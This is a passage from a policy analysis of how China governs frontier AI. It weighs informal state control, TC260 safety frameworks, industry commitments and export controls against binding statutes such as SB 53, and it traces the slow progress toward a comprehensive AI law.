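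Lawyers disagree about whether Article 20 binds anyone. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* describes the article as combining support for the industry with requirements on risk. Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it. Concordia's reading is better, because the state is the subject of every sentence in the article. A developer that skips a risk assessment has not broken Article 20, though a regulator could cite the article when writing a rule that imposes a duty. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), expects it to serve as a legal foundation for such rules.

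The most detailed official text on frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, grades systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them. It recommends circuit breakers under human authority. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures across a system's life, starting with research and development, which the binding rules do not cover. At that stage, the framework recommends that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

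*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads version 2.0 as a sign that officials are increasingly concerned about the misuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. According to China Daily, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0's new principle on loss of control must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

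TC260 replaced that version with 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and updated the list of risks and recommended responses. The framework's stated purpose is to build consensus and improve the ability to handle risks. Like its predecessors, it is guidance, and it sets no penalties for developers that ignore it.

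Officials have added several other texts in 2026, but these have not changed the situation much. In May the internet regulator, the NDRC and the industry ministry published guidelines on AI agents, according to Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The World Internet Conference (2026) describes TC260's ethics guidelines from the same month as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The committee has also proposed eight standards for agent security. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report behind these standards deals mostly with data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy.

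In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, agreeing to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had already joined the international commitments that governments collected at the Seoul AI summit that May. The most thorough Chinese risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory rather than one of the main developers. It assesses the frontier risks of current models.

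Companies appear to be doing more than signing documents. The autumn 2026 headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of GLM-5.3 and limits on Kimi's help with cyberattacks. But based on its tests, Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. No regulator can fine a company for breaking one of these promises unless the conduct also violates a rule.

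### The case that informal control is enough

Webster comes closest to the view that China can manage without a statute, since he is certain that the government can stop companies from releasing weights, but he doesn't argue against having one. Companies would have reason to obey because, according to a Lawfare analysis, they depend on state resources, which pushes them to align with the government's priorities. On this view, a law would only write down an authority that everyone already recognises.

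The argument that these controls can replace regulation has some merit. A developer that needs chips, export licences and permission for a share listing has more to lose from angering the Chinese government than from a fine under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation. Officials can also exert informal control quickly, which helps because frontier models change faster than legislatures can pass laws.

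Even when companies obey, officials can forbid only what they know about. Much of SB 53 and the EU AI Act is meant to give regulators information they would not otherwise have. GLM-5.3's cyber abilities surprised even Z.ai, and a ministry with no right to the company's test results would presumably have learned of them later. No report shows whether officials examined the model before Z.ai published its weights.

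The reported instructions to developers have mostly concerned matters other than safety. Officials have told developers which chips to buy, whose money to refuse and where their engineers may travel. No published account describes an official telling a developer to test for biological risks, guard its weights better or delay a release until it had fixed a safety problem. Officials may have made such requests, since informal control leaves few records, but journalists have uncovered many of the other instructions.

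It is also unclear who would be responsible for making such a request. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no American institution is clearly responsible for the evaluation and release of frontier models, and finds a similar problem in China. The Chinese bodies it lists as involved include the internet regulator, the industry ministry, state security and the army. A company could receive different advice from two of them, or assume that somebody else had checked.

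The most serious objection comes from the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whose book *High Wire* (2024) describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. Agencies tend to leave a favoured industry alone until the top leadership becomes alarmed, then compete to show their zeal and go too far. Her main example is the campaign against internet platforms that began in late 2020. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, years of light control will end in a sudden clampdown after an accident. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly think the government could quickly restrict open weights after a major incident. By then people would have copied the dangerous model, and the restrictions would come too late to contain it.

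In a separate article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that the written rules are also more lenient than they look. She finds that they give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. This could help Chinese companies in the short term, but she warns that delays in regulation may contribute to accidents or even disasters. If she is right, passing a statute would not be enough, because an agency responsible for promoting an industry may not want to enforce it.

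### The case that the controls are about keeping technology at home

Trade law professor Cui Fan and Nanfengchuang writer Rong both defend the export catalogue as a way to protect valuable Chinese technology. Their defence implies that the controls have little to do with safety in SB 53's sense of preventing catastrophic harm, whoever suffers it.

These controls depend far more on where a model is than on what it does. Installing a restricted model on a bank's server in Frankfurt requires a licence, but installing it on one in Shanghai requires no export approval, even though it could do just as much damage there. The Manus order, the guidance on American investors and the travel limits similarly keep companies, money or people within Beijing's reach.

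MOFCOM disputes this account. In its answers to reporters on 16 October, the ministry put safe and controllable AI ahead of its other reasons for the AI entries. The ban on malicious-code tools supports the ministry's position, as does a less noticed part of the same announcement, which would prohibit the export of technology involving pathogenic microorganisms in order to protect public health and biosecurity. So officials sometimes use the export catalogue to prevent misuse, and could add a biological AI tool to it on the same grounds.

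The two aims are harder to separate in Mandarin because, as Webster notes, safety and security are generally the same word. In his July speech, Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control, which can mean an AI system escaping its operators or the state losing control of a technology. An official who stops weights from reaching a foreign buyer may sincerely regard that as AI safety.

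Chinese experts disagree on how urgent the more catastrophic risks are. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that loss of control over very advanced AI is possible but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. The internet regulator, however, flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI in September 2026, Concordia AI reported. The regulator has no part in running the export catalogue, which may help explain why that concern appears in guidance while a trade ministry holds the binding power.

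Most of these controls serve to keep technology in China, but that is a less accurate description of what officials want. Officials can use export controls to block a dangerous release abroad, but those controls give them no reason to examine a model that stays in China.

### The case that informal practice becomes written rule

China often tries a policy before legislating. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann showed how national leaders let local officials experiment with economic reforms, then spread the ones that worked. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a related "small-incision" approach to AI, in which regulators write narrow rules for one technology or use at a time, on top of existing data and cybersecurity laws.

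At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the high-technology department at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said China would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a basic, comprehensive law, according to Caixin. She also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. If those became binding, they could cover models before release and their use inside companies.

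The dates of the controls on technology, money and people give this view mixed support.

| Subject | Informal step | Written step | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign access to top models | Ministry talks with developers, June 2026 | Draft catalogue, October 2026 | Good |
| Travel by AI staff | Advice, February 2025; approval list reported in May 2026 | State Council order, July 2026 | Partial: the order covers rule-breakers, not the list |
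| American investment | Guidance, spring 2026 | None | None yet |
| Nvidia chips | Guidance, from September 2024 | None | Poor |
| Recommendation algorithms | Negotiation with Washington, September 2025 | Catalogue entry, August 2020 | Reversed |
| Foreign purchase of AI companies | Founders summoned, March 2026 | Review measures, December 2020 | Reversed |

The talks on model exports support the theory most clearly. Officials discussed several options with companies and four months later published a draft that kept some of those ideas and dropped others. Even here, "trial" may be too strong a word. The talks look more like ordinary consultation before a rule, since nobody is known to have tested the limits on a company during those four months.

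The guidance on chips fits worst. It is more than two years old, and officials have changed it repeatedly without publishing anything. They probably value that flexibility, which a written rule would remove. The guidance on American money may or may not become a written rule. RANE reports that in July 2026, a few months after the first private instructions, officials were considering restrictions on funding for AI start-ups.

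In the last two rows, the written power came first and informal dealing followed. Officials had a catalogue entry covering TikTok's algorithm but settled its future in talks with the United States. They had written procedures for reviewing foreign investment but still got much of their leverage over Manus by calling its founders to Beijing. Publishing a rule evidently doesn't end informal dealing, and it can give officials another approval to bargain with.

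Even if informal practice came before the written rule, that would be weak evidence that the practice caused the rule. For example, the outbound investment regulations followed the Manus order, but the State Council had planned them before it. Looking only at subjects that now have a rule also makes the theory seem stronger than it is, because guidance that failed or was abandoned may never become public.

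In safety, the informal stage consists of published guidance rather than private instructions. One encouraging precedent began in February 2024, when TC260 issued a technical document on the security of generative AI services, setting out what companies should check before filing with the internet regulator. A national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. It remained formally voluntary, but companies that wanted their services approved had good reason to follow it. A future TC260 standard on dangerous capabilities could gain force in the same way, which is roughly what Compliance Week proposes.

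TC260 has published three versions of the governance framework in two years, and none has yet created a duty for frontier developers. Cheung and Wang think Beijing may introduce tiered governance for open-weight models, with stricter treatment for riskier ones. So far, the only draft rule with tiers is the export catalogue.

The comprehensive law has moved even more slowly. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discussed a draft by Chinese scholars that August. The law was on the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not the plan for 2025. An NDRC spokesperson promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up the legislation, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and scholars published further drafts that autumn. The scholars' drafts have no legal force, and the government has not released a text of its own.

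Chinese officials have turned practice into rules fastest where they wanted to control what leaves the country. They took four months to get from talks about model exports to a draft with numerical limits, but three years after announcing an AI law, they have not proposed any binding test for dangerous capabilities.
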